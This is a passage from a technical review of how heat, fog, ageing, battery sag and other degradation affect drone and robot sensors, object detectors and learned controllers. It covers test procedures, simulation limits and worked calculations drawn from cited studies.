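| Dark electrons per pixel | 1.25 | 475 |
| Noise in a black pixel, in electrons | 8 | 23 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, night scene (50 electrons) | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, daylight (5,000 electrons) | 70 | 67 |

Heat hardly affects a camera's daytime images, but at night it halves the quality of a dim pixel. Even with the 140-fold estimate, the noise in a black pixel is 15 electrons, almost twice the normal level. A tester who heats a camera under bright laboratory lights will miss most of this effect.

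Pixels also differ in dark current, by about 10 electrons per second on this sensor. If those differences grow 380-fold too, they add a fixed pattern of about 38 electrons to every 10-millisecond picture, which is more than the random noise. A camera can subtract the pattern using a picture taken in darkness, but only if both pictures are taken at the same temperature. ams-OSRAM bars the CMV20000 from traffic applications and limits it to surroundings of 70 °C, so the 85 °C column describes a sensor outside its rated limits.

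Car makers can buy sensors that tolerate heat better. In *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, Innocent, Velichko and colleagues report almost no change between room temperature and 80 °C, a very small loss at 100 °C and a noticeable one at 125 °C.

Some pixels, called hot pixels, leak far more current than the rest and appear as bright dots that stay in the same place from picture to picture. *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors* (2017) reports that about 0.19% of pixels were very hot, which would be about 37,000 dots on a 20-megapixel sensor. In *TEQUILA* (2026), cooling another sensor from −10 to −20 °C cut the share of pixels above one threshold from 1 in 430 to 1 in 1,200.

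Cameras fill in known bad pixels using neighbouring pixels, so they need a list of the bad ones. For its KAC-12040 sensor, onsemi supplies a list made at 29 °C. Pixels that become noticeable only at 70 °C may not be on that list.

The same data sheet shows that a shorter exposure isn't always a remedy. The KAC-12040 can expose all its pixels at once and store each pixel's charge until the electronics read its row. At 40 °C, each pixel's storage typically gains 1,200 electrons per second, compared with 4.6 in its light-sensitive part. Pixels in the last row wait 13.9 milliseconds and gain about 17 electrons each, however short the exposure.

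Some sensors also heat themselves because a processor is stacked directly under the pixels. In *Dynamic Temperature Management of Near-Sensor Processing for Energy-Efficient High-Fidelity Imaging* (2021), Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues simulated a design that draws 2.5 W. When the processor paused in the simulation, the pixels cooled by 13 °C within 20 milliseconds, enough to cut dark current by almost three quarters. A heat test with the processor idle would therefore leave the pixels much cooler than they are in use.

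### Focus, alignment, power, water and light

Camera parts expand as they warm, which moves the lens relative to the sensor. Aluminium grows by about 23 millionths of its length per degree, so a 20 mm lens holder that warms by 65 °C gets 30 µm longer. With an f/2 lens, 30 µm of defocus spreads each point of light over a disc 15 µm wide. Through a 6 mm lens, a person half a metre wide and 100 m away covers 30 µm of the sensor's width, so the blur is half as wide as the person's image. At 10 m, it is a twentieth as wide. Lens designers compensate for expansion, but rarely perfectly.

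Heat also shifts the image sideways. *Assessing the Influence of Temperature Changes on the Geometric Stability* reports that the optical centre of a Samsung phone's image moved by up to 33 pixels after the phone warmed by about 26 °C. At a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 33-pixel shift makes an obstacle 20 m away appear 22 cm from its true position. The image still looks normal, so nobody would notice the error without a calibration target.

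Supply voltage matters because pixels draw current in bursts. The CMV20000 image sensor normally draws 20 mA on its pixel supply but peaks at 8 A, and the supply has to stay between 2.9 and 3.1 V. At that peak, a resistance of 12.5 milliohms between the supply and the sensor would lower 3.0 V to the 2.9 V limit, unless capacitors beside the chip deliver the burst. If the electronics read rows at different moments, these dips can cause light and dark bands in the image.

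Vibration can loosen connectors and blur images. Dirt on a camera is easy to recognise in a recording because it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. Mist lowers contrast across a wide area of the image, and it can form inside the camera, where a wiper can't reach it. In darkness, automatic exposure times lengthen, which increases motion blur. A drone turning at 100 degrees per second turns one degree during a 10-millisecond exposure.

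### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. As a lidar ages, its lasers lose power and its detectors get noisier, which adds stray points in empty air. Wear in a rotating scanner narrows its field of view. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) adds that extreme cold can spoil the lubrication and make parts brittle. Lidars without moving parts avoid this, but there is little evidence yet on how long they last in bad weather.

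The light that returns from a large surface at range $R$ falls with $R^2$, and fog weakens it in both directions:

$$P \propto \frac{e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses this exponential for three densities of fog. It defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 3 divided by the visibility. The table applies the formula to a lidar with a range of 200 m in clear air, assuming that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light as much as visible light.

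| Visibility | Light returning from 50 m, compared with clear air | Range of the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 16% | 63 m |
| 100 m | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 31 m |

The real loss can be worse, because droplets near the sensor reflect light themselves and the lidar may report them as objects.

A count of valid returns can hide such failures. *AVD* (2026), a robotic wheelchair project, tested a lidar on a matte box, a translucent bottle, a reflective panel and crumpled foil against a cluttered background, and counted the share of forward measurements that gave any valid range. If the beam passed through the bottle and hit a wall behind it, the measurement still counted as valid, although the lidar had missed the bottle. A better test compares the measured range with the true distance to the target.

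Fog and darkness affect radar much less, but water or dirt on its cover absorbs the signal. The strength of the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a film of water halves the signal on the way out and again on the way back, the detection range falls by 29%. Heat can also lower the gain of the amplifiers. The least obvious failure is a ghost target, which looks like a normal detection but is of something that isn't there. It appears when the signal bounces off a wall or guard rail on its way back.

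### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

Small gyroscopes on a chip, which measure rotation, report a slow rotation even when they are still. *Model Evaluation of a Transformable CubeSat for Nonholonomic Attitude Reorientation* (2025) lists this bias among the main errors in such gyroscopes, along with wrong scaling, misaligned axes and sensitivity to acceleration. The researchers measured and removed the bias a few minutes before each test.

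A drone does much the same before take-off, but the bias changes as the chip warms up. Suppose it shifts by 0.01 degrees per second for each degree Celsius, and the chip warms by 10 °C after the correction. The flight computer then sees a false rotation $b$ of 0.1 degrees per second. After a time $t$ its idea of level is wrong by $bt$, so it mistakes a part $g\,b\,t$ of gravity for sideways acceleration. Adding that up twice gives a position error of

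$$x = \frac{g\,b\,t^3}{6}$$

The drift reaches 2.9 m after 10 seconds and 77 m after 30. The camera or satellite positioning normally corrects it, so it becomes dangerous only when low sun blinds the camera or the satellite signal fails.

Vibration can produce a similar error. If software reads the accelerometer 1,000 times a second without filtering, a 990 Hz motor vibration looks like a 10 Hz movement in the data. A bench test without the motors running won't show this error.

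### A test procedure

Testing starts with the sensor alone in a temperature chamber. For a camera, the tester covers the lens and takes dark pictures at several exposure times, then photographs an evenly lit surface and a sharp test chart. The tester should repeat this series at temperatures from below the rated range to above it, at the lowest and highest supply voltages, and log the chip's own temperature. A stationary gyroscope needs only a long recording at each temperature.

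The test equipment can itself cause errors. Optikos warns in *Innovative Test Method for Validating Image Quality Performance of Automotive Lenses* that water can condense in the light path and that the chamber can add to the measured focus shift. In *Accurate laboratory testing of low-frequency triaxial vibration sensors under various environmental conditions* (2025), the team first compared its accelerometer rig with an established one at 23 °C, then waited an hour after each temperature change.

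The tester should also bring the sensor back to its starting temperature. In *Temperature Compensation Method for Digital Cameras in 2D and 3D Measurement Applications*, a camera's image didn't return to its original position after heating and cooling, and repeated runs gave unpredictable results. A correction table built only from measurements taken as the temperature rose would have been wrong for that camera.

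Testing for ageing takes longer. *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging* (Pandey, 2026) put six production cameras through 2,000 thermal cycles, equivalent to 80% of their life under a standard fatigue model. The plane of best focus moved, but all six cameras stayed above the chosen sharpness threshold. With only six cameras tested, the failure rate in the population could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

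Next, the tester connects the network and points the healthy and degraded sensors at the same scenes. The score should be the network's missed and false detections at each distance and light level, not picture quality. If 300 independent scenes, rather than repeated frames of the same scene, produce no new misses, the $3/p$ rule puts the rate of new misses below 1% with about 95% confidence.

Testers cannot heat a camera in front of every street scene, so they have to simulate the scenes they cannot test. The most faithful method is to record images at each temperature with no light reaching the sensor, then add them to raw images before the camera applies noise reduction and sharpening. Testers then compare a few simulated cases with real ones from the chamber. If the network makes different errors on the two, the simulation needs correcting before anyone relies on the thousands of other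 cases.

### Networks reading degraded sensors

The clearest test of a camera and object detectors together concerns focus. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, rebuilt an automotive camera so that its sensor could move relative to the lens. They photographed people, bicycles and cars from 2 to 100 m away, at nine focus settings from +30 to −50 µm, and ran several ready-made object detectors on the pictures.

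The detectors handled defocus well up to 40 m. At 60 m they were acceptable only when the defocus was small, and beyond that they missed more than half the objects. At 100 m they found one object or none. Distance probably explains part of this, since small objects are hard to detect in sharp pictures too. Almost everything the detectors reported was really there, so the output doesn't reveal the failure and looks like that of a working detector on an emptier road.

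The evidence on heat is weaker. Kodukula and colleagues warmed a phone-type sensor with a heat gun in a dark room. At the long exposure and high amplification that low light requires, noise began to rise at temperatures as low as 52 °C, despite the sensor's built-in noise correction. But they tested their networks on ordinary photographs with artificial random noise added, not on pictures from the hot sensor. The artificial noise lacks a hot sensor's fixed pattern and hot pixels, so the accuracy loss they found may not match the loss with a hot camera.

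*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) measured how confident a detector was about a vehicle at different distances in rain and darkness, but a network can be confident and wrong. *Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning* (2021) measured accuracy on outdoor surveillance cameras over a full day and found that person detection accuracy varied by up to 38% between periods. Some of that variation may come from changes in the crowd rather than the light.

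Laboratory tests can control the light, but the set-up then affects the result. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six lighting conditions, and a method called Lens that picks the camera's exposure settings to suit the network. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, rebuilt the experiment with 20 of the pictures and a lamp at five brightness levels. They changed only the size of the print and the camera's zoom. These are the average accuracies of 12 network configurations:

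| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Print size and zoom changed accuracy by 34 points, and Lens lost its 21-point advantage. An accuracy figure from a dimmed camera therefore means little without the figure for the same set-up in good light.

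The last column suggests that better exposure control could still help, but it exaggerates the gain. It shows the best of 27 settings, chosen after seeing the answers, so it also includes lucky guesses. Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects under three kinds of light, and Lens again had no advantage on average. That test had only 12 cases, so one answer changes the score by 8 points.

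### How well artificial corruption predicts real damage

Most robustness tests alter existing pictures instead of testing the camera. ImageNet-C, the best-known set, adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage at five strengths. These strengths don't correspond to temperatures or distances in micrometres, so developers can't use them to decide at what temperature to ground the drone.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored the networks, all trained on clear pictures, on 15 artificial corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the networks. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in real scores that the artificial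 scores account for.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four together | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing networks. That is reasonable for choosing between two networks, though some of the agreement may only reflect that better networks do better on everything. The result doesn't support a safety claim, because networks could keep the same ranking while losing 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog.

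Testers need the results for individual conditions, and two of these are poor. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The brightness corruption does not predict performance at night well because it lightens images, while real night images are darker and have more noise and longer exposures.

*Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations* points out that the usual benchmarks apply a simple blur and leave out the different blur shapes that real lenses produce.

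Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit that covers more kinds of damage, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It can switch a fault on for a burst of frames and label each frame, which helps in testing whether software detects the fault. But the routines imitate a fault's symptoms rather than its physics, and the examples show altered data but no measurements of any network's accuracy.

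### Automotive temperature grades

Car makers usually require chips to pass AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests from the Automotive Electronics Council. Its grades specify the temperature of the surrounding air:

| Grade | Range |
|---|---|
| 0 | −40 to 150 °C |
| 1 | −40 to 125 °C |
| 2 | −40 to 105 °C |
| 3 | −40 to 85 °C |

The main life test runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at high temperature, and none may fail. A chip passes if it still meets its data sheet afterwards, but an image sensor's data sheet may allow a lot of noise. For example, onsemi's limit for the storage dark current of the KAC-12040 is 5,000 electrons per second, four times the typical value. A network tested on a typical sensor may perform worse on one near that limit.

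The grade covers the sensor chip but not the lens in front of it. A session abstract from AutoSens, a conference on vehicle sensors, describes testing two cameras with the same automotive-grade sensor and the same lens from −40 to 120 °C. The fixed-focus camera lost sharpness at the extremes, while the autofocus camera stayed sharper. The abstract promotes the autofocus camera, but the comparison still shows that a camera with a qualified sensor can produce blurred images within the sensor's rated temperature range.

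*Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that the two usual measures of a windscreen's quality, its refractive power and how much fine contrast it preserves, are not sufficient when a neural network processes the image. Engineers have to measure how much blur or noise the network tolerates and derive the optical limits from that.

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the conditions. A camera that produces a noisy picture at 80 °C has not malfunctioned if the noise is within the limits on its data sheet. Its temperature grade does not show whether a network using that picture will miss a pedestrian. Only a test of the camera and network together, at that temperature and in that light, would catch the failure.

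## Testing learned controllers outside their training conditions

A drone can locate every obstacle in view and still crash because its motors no longer respond as they did in training. Most learned controllers, or policies, for drones and walking robots come from reinforcement learning, in which the policy steers a simulated machine millions of times and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a reward, such as points for progress towards a target. Others learn from logs of real runs. Either way, the policy fits the mass, motors, battery and delays of the machine it was trained on, and these properties change on real machines.

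| Change | Effect on control |
|---|---|
| Battery runs down or sags under load | The same command gives less thrust |
| Motors heat up | Little, until a protection circuit cuts the power |
| Joints wear | Slack delays each movement, and friction uses up torque |
| Added load | Every movement takes more effort, and an off-centre load tips the machine |
| Processor slows down when hot | Commands arrive late |
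| Wind | Forces appear that no command caused |
| Ice | Wheels and feet slip however strong the motors are, and iced propellers lift less |

### Why slow degradation stays hidden

A controller compares the machine's position with its target many times a second and corrects the difference. If the motors of a hovering drone weaken by a few percent, the drone sinks slightly, the controller commands more thrust, and the drone comes back up. This feedback keeps the position nearly right while it drives the motors harder. An operator who watches only the position notices nothing until a motor reaches its maximum (saturation), after which a larger command has no effect.

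Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured how suddenly this happens. Their 38 g drone flew circles of radius $r = 1$ m. Holding height while turning at speed $v$ takes a thrust of

$$T = m\sqrt{g^2 + (v^2/r)^2}$$

before air drag and steering. The drone's default software capped requests at 0.73 N. At 3.36 m/s, which needs 0.57 N, the drone strayed about 4 cm from the circle. At 3.84 m/s, which needs 0.67 N, it strayed 14.3 cm. A 14% rise in speed made the error three and a half times larger. Raising the cap to 0.92 N cut the error to 8.5 cm, so the cap had caused much of it. A tester who stopped at 3.36 m/s would have had no hint of the problem.

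Other changes, such as motor heat and late computation, give no gradual warning. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 °C. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) needs about 4.3 milliseconds of computing for each camera frame, and a new frame arrives every 11 milliseconds. If the processor throttled to half speed, the work would take 8.6 milliseconds and still finish in time. At a third of full speed, it would take 12.9 milliseconds, and the drone would start missing frames.

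Late commands can also make a machine oscillate. If it sways at a frequency $f$ and each correction arrives $\tau$ seconds late, the correction lags the motion by $360 f \tau$ degrees. At 180 degrees, the correction pushes in exactly the wrong direction. A sway of 5 Hz and a delay of 30 milliseconds give a lag of 54 degrees, enough to use up the stability margin of many controllers.

### A drone with a low battery

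Suppose the drone has a four-cell lithium battery that supplies 16.8 V when full, and that its full thrust is then 2.0 times its weight. A propeller's speed rises roughly in proportion to the voltage, and its thrust with the square of its speed. When the battery has fallen to 14.0 V, the thrust left is

$$\left(\frac{14.0}{16.8}\right)^2 = 0.69$$

of the original, or 1.4 times the drone's weight. The square law is a little pessimistic for some drones. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found that rotor speed on their drone grew with voltage to the power 0.80, which makes thrust grow with roughly the power 1.6.

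| | 16.8 V | 14.0 V, square law | 14.0 V, power 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust divided by weight | 2.0 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Share of full thrust needed to hover | 50% | 72% | 67% |
| Steepest tilt without losing height | 60° | 44° | 48° |
| Height needed to stop a 5 m/s descent | 1.3 m | 3.3 m | 2.6 m |

A drone policy trained only at full charge can hover too low as the battery drains. Many policies react only to the latest sensor readings, so they command extra thrust only while the drone is below its target height. At 14.0 V, the thrust command needed to hover is 44% higher than in training. If the policy adds 2% for each centimetre of error, the drone settles 22 cm too low. Many flight controllers correct this by raising the motor command as the voltage falls, but they cannot raise the maximum thrust.

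Fast manoeuvres are more dangerous at low voltage. A policy trained to fly quickly starts to brake a 5 m/s descent 1.3 m above the ground, because that height was always enough in training. At 14.0 V, the drone hits the ground at 3.9 m/s with every motor at full power. At the same voltage, in a turn at 60° of tilt, the upward part of its full thrust supports only 69% of its weight, so it accelerates downward at 3 m/s². Full power also lowers the voltage further. The same motors steer the drone, and when one saturates, the firmware on Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' drone lowers all four by the same amount to preserve the differences between them, which reduces lift even more.

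*Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported how low battery voltage affected a real drone, an earlier small model. The drone's behaviour shifted clearly below 3.65 V per cell (14.6 V for a four-cell battery), and at low voltage it became uncontrollable. This happened with both its built-in classical controller and the learned one. The limits in the table come from the motors and battery, so no controller can remove them, but a better one would brake earlier.

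### Varying the physics during training

The commonest remedy is to train on many slightly different machines, which engineers call domain randomization. At the start of each practice run the simulator draws new values $\xi$ for mass, thrust, drag, delay and so on, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best average reward over all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

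Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) gives a typical recipe. It varies drag by 50% and the delay before thrust responds by 40%, and it adds random pushes lasting a third of a second. Varying one quantity can also cover several effects. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) varies gravity, because a drone with a weak battery hovers much like a healthy one under stronger gravity. At 14.0 V, the example drone would hover as if gravity were 14.1 m/s² instead of 9.8.

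Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, tested how much variation a policy needs. They measured two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, and trained policies with every measured value varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. Each policy then flew a real figure-eight course three times for 12 seconds, first on a full battery and last on a nearly empty one. These are the results for the 3-inch drone:

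| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in the three real flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
| 20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 |

The policy trained without variation was among the best in simulation but failed in real flight. It failed even on a full battery, so the cause was the general mismatch between the simulated model and the real drone. The other policies performed only slightly worse as the battery drained, but the 12-second flights were too short to heat the motors much, so the flights barely tested the effect of motor heat.

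Variation in training helps only within the range trained on, or slightly beyond it. The policy trained with 30% variation on the 3-inch drone crashed in 99.8% of simulated flights on the 5-inch drone. At 14.0 V, the example drone has 69% of its full thrust, just outside a training range of 70 to 130%. The half of that range above 100% is wasted because it represents batteries stronger than a full one. A range of about 60 to 105% would use the training time better.

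Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain in *RAPTOR* that a policy has to be cautious when it can't tell which machine it is controlling. It must choose the action that would save the weakest machine it might be controlling, even when the actual machine could do more.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 against other AI teams and three human world champions. The team varied most model parameters by 40 to 50% in training, and found that more cautious policies flew slower but more reliably. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, and the drone kept flying. This is limited evidence that the controller tolerates such errors, because a lap that ended in a crash could not have been the fastest.

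Developers can measure how the real machine behaves instead of guessing a range of conditions to simulate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done for Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in real races. The simulator included a battery model, because the motor speed for a given command depends on the voltage. The team then flew the drone for about 50 seconds, measured where its flight differed from the simulation, and trained the policy further on the corrected simulation. Swift won 15 of 25 races. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensing, three rival methods, including a policy trained with random variation, could not finish a lap.

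This seems to contradict Ferede and colleagues, who found that variation made the difference between success and failure. But they centred their ranges on measurements of the actual drone, while the rival policies in the Swift tests started from idealised physics. Variation works best around a model that is roughly right. A measured model goes out of date as the battery ages, and Swift's was also fitted to one track.

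### Estimating conditions in flight

A policy can be less cautious if it can identify which machine it is controlling, and the simplest way is to measure the machine's condition. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave one policy the battery voltage, averaged over 10 seconds, as an input. With the higher thrust cap, this cut the error on the 3.84 m/s circle from 8.5 to 7.2 cm, and the average time for a 20-lap race from 99.8 to 95.2 seconds. The 2019 experiment had found that voltage improved predictions of the drone's motion by less than 1%, since recent movements already reveal most of the same information. The newer result suggests that voltage matters mainly near the limit, where a policy needs a measure of its reserve before using it. But the policy now depends on a voltage sensor, and in simulation it flew circles less accurately when given a voltage recording from a different battery state.

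Many quantities have no sensor, and the controller has to infer them from how the machine responds. Neural-Fly, a controller for flight in wind, does this with a simple structure. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, estimate the wind's force on the drone as

$$\hat{f} = \phi(x)\,\hat{a}$$

where $x$ is the drone's current motion. The network $\phi$ learned from 12 minutes of flight what wind forces on this kind of drone look like in general, and it stays fixed. The short list of numbers $\hat{a}$ describes today's wind, and the controller updates it continually from the tracking error and the error in the predicted force. Because only a few numbers change, the update is fast and O'Connell and colleagues could prove that it stays stable.

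The controller was trained in winds of up to 6.1 m/s and tested in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 m/s. The drone weighed 2.6 kg and had a maximum thrust of 2.2 times its weight. The table gives the drone's average distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| L1, classical adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
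| INDI, classical adaptive | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

Neural-Fly performed best at every wind speed tested, including twice the speed it was trained on. But its lead over INDI, which estimates the unexplained force from measured acceleration, shrank from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest wind, beyond the range of its training data. A test of a learned controller should therefore include a well-tuned classical controller for comparison. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) found that such a controller matched or beat learned policies in steady accuracy for a hovering drone.

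Newer policies learn to adapt without a separate formula. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) adds a network that takes the last 100 pairs of states and commands, which cover a fifth of a second of flight, and summarises them for the policy. Eschmann and colleagues trained one small network with a memory to fly almost any quadcopter. They simulated 1,000 different drones, trained a policy for each, and then trained the small network to imitate all 1,000 policies.

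A single learned controller flew ten real drones weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. On one of them, its tracking error was 19 cm, against 17 cm for a policy trained specifically for that drone. It also handled conditions absent from its training, such as different types of propeller on the same drone, and hovered while carrying slightly more than the manufacturer's maximum payload. In a simulator, it controlled a drone with a thrust of 12 times its weight, although training had covered only up to 5 times. It held height poorly in that test, which involved too much thrust, an easier problem than too little.

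The best evidence on how learned controllers handle a failing battery comes from Verraest and colleagues, whose drone policy estimates the motors' maximum speed during flight. In one flight on a worn-down battery, that speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the trained range of 2,480 to 3,720. Because thrust is proportional to the square of motor speed, the drone lost about 53% of its maximum thrust. The policy tracked the drop, changed the drone's path and finished all five laps.

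It could tolerate this loss because it accelerated at up to 6 g with a fresh battery. The same loss would leave the example drone with thrust of 0.95 times its weight, and it would fall whatever its policy did. The result also comes from a single flight. The policy's estimates settle in about a second at the start of a flight, which is fast enough for a draining battery but slow for a sudden fault. A hovering drone that loses 31% of its thrust and doesn't react for one second drops 1.5 m.

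### Limiting what the policy can do

Developers can also restrict the policy's commands so that it never uses the last of the machine's reserve. The default thrust cap on the small drone did this, but it also limited the drone's speed. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues raised the speed to 4.08 m/s as a stress test, the higher cap became a disadvantage for the policy without voltage input, which did worse than the policy with the default cap. The policy that received the voltage was still the most accurate.

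In a related design, the policy chooses only a direction and speed, and a classical controller runs the motors. *GustPilot* (2026) uses an adaptive INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) controller, and its policy earned more reward in training than a policy paired with a standard controller.

Motor temperature is the limiting factor for walking robots, and ordinary training can't teach a policy to manage it because a motor heats up over tens of minutes while a training episode lasts seconds. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) calculate that 10 W of extra heating warms a motor by half a degree in 20 seconds but eventually by about 20 degrees. The reward for a cooler gait therefore arrives too late for the algorithm to connect it to the steps that produced it.

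Three groups have found ways around this:

- *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) penalises overheating directly. With a 3 kg load, the robot walked for 27 minutes instead of 7, by Ségas and colleagues' account. But it kept to cautious postures even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on slopes and stairs.
- Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, freeze a good walking policy and train a second one that adds small corrections. A penalty keeps the corrections near zero until the motors pass about 50 °C. A Unitree A1 with 3 kg walked for over 13 minutes on mixed terrain, compared with about 5 for the frozen policy alone.
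- Ségas and colleagues penalise the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. This depends on the torques and speeds of the current steps, so the training algorithm gets an answer at once.

Ségas and colleagues solve 13 linked heat-balance equations to find the eventual temperatures of the robot's twelve motors and its body. They then combine the motor temperatures into a single score in which the hottest dominates, on a scale where 40 °C is 0 and 80 °C is 1. A robot with one motor at 80 °C and eleven at 50 °C has the same average as a robot with all twelve at 52.5 °C, which is 0.31 on this scale, but only the first robot is in danger. Their formula gives 0.88 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

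On a real Go2 carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, a policy trained without this penalty overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. A policy trained with the penalty walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty, with its hottest motor 14 °C below the cutoff. The room was also warmer in its test, at 26 °C instead of 22 °C. The 14 °C margin would disappear in air at around 40 °C, so the robot might still overheat on a hot day.

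### Finding the boundary

A test starts with a definition of failure, such as straying more than half a metre from the path. The tester should also record how close each motor came to its maximum, because the motors approach their limits long before the machine goes off course.

The tester first varies one condition at a time in simulation and keeps the rest normal. For the drone, the six conditions might be voltage, payload, wind, delay, motor wear and air temperature. Testing ten levels of each gives 60 settings. By the $3/p$ rule, each setting needs about 300 flights without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%.

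Then come pairs. Assume that the drone needs a thrust of at least 1.3 times its weight, enough to tilt by 40° without losing height. At 14.0 V it has 1.39 and passes. With 20% extra weight on a full battery it has 1.67 and passes. With both it has 1.16 and fails, though neither test alone gave a reason to expect it. The square law gives the boundary:

| Extra weight | Lowest voltage that leaves 1.3 times the weight |
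|---|---|
| None | 13.5 V |
| 10% | 14.2 V |
| 20% | 14.8 V |
| 30% | 15.4 V |

The real boundary lies at a higher voltage, because steering uses some of the thrust and voltage sag reduces it. To find the boundary, the tester starts with one voltage that passes and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and repeats with the half that contains the boundary. Six halvings narrow a 4.8 V range to less than 0.1 V. A coarse sweep should come first, because halving assumes that performance only gets worse as the voltage falls, but the unvaried policy that Ferede and colleagues tested passed more gates on its emptiest battery than on its full one.

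Testing six conditions two at a time, with ten values of each condition and 300 flights per setting, requires 15 pairs, 1,500 settings and 450,000 flights. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained with a simulator running 6,144 drones side by side. At 12 seconds per flight, such a simulator would finish these tests in about 15 minutes even if it ran no faster than real time. At that speed, testing every combination of all six conditions would take about a week, and ten conditions would take nearly 200 years.

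For combinations of more than two conditions, the tester has to search for bad cases instead of covering everything. The program scores each simulated flight, for example by the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, and looks for the conditions that give the lowest score. It simulates a few thousand random combinations, keeps the worst tenth, draws new combinations close to those, and repeats. The search should include timing, because a gust just as the drone starts to brake does more harm than the same gust in a hover. The conditions also need plausible limits, because otherwise the search will return useless cases, such as a crash in a hurricane with an empty battery.

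### Where simulation misleads

This kind of search tends to find errors in the simulator as well as weaknesses in the policy. Simulators can also hide real failures, and they are usually too optimistic near the limit. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' simulation predicted racing lap times to within about a tenth of a second, but it underestimated the tracking error on the 4.08 m/s circle. The real motors saturated more often than the simulated ones.

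Bahnam and colleagues similarly found that a drone's simulated lap times matched its real ones, but its simulated crash rates were unreliable because the simulator left out the errors the drone makes when estimating its position from its camera. A simulator's accuracy on speed is therefore no reason to trust its failure rates.

It is also easy to leave delays out of a simulation. Several of the real drones that Eschmann and colleagues flew bobbed up and down, although the simulated ones had not. When they delayed the speed readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the simulated drones bobbed too. They concluded that delays in the firmware mattered more than errors in the drone's mass or thrust, both of which are easy to measure.

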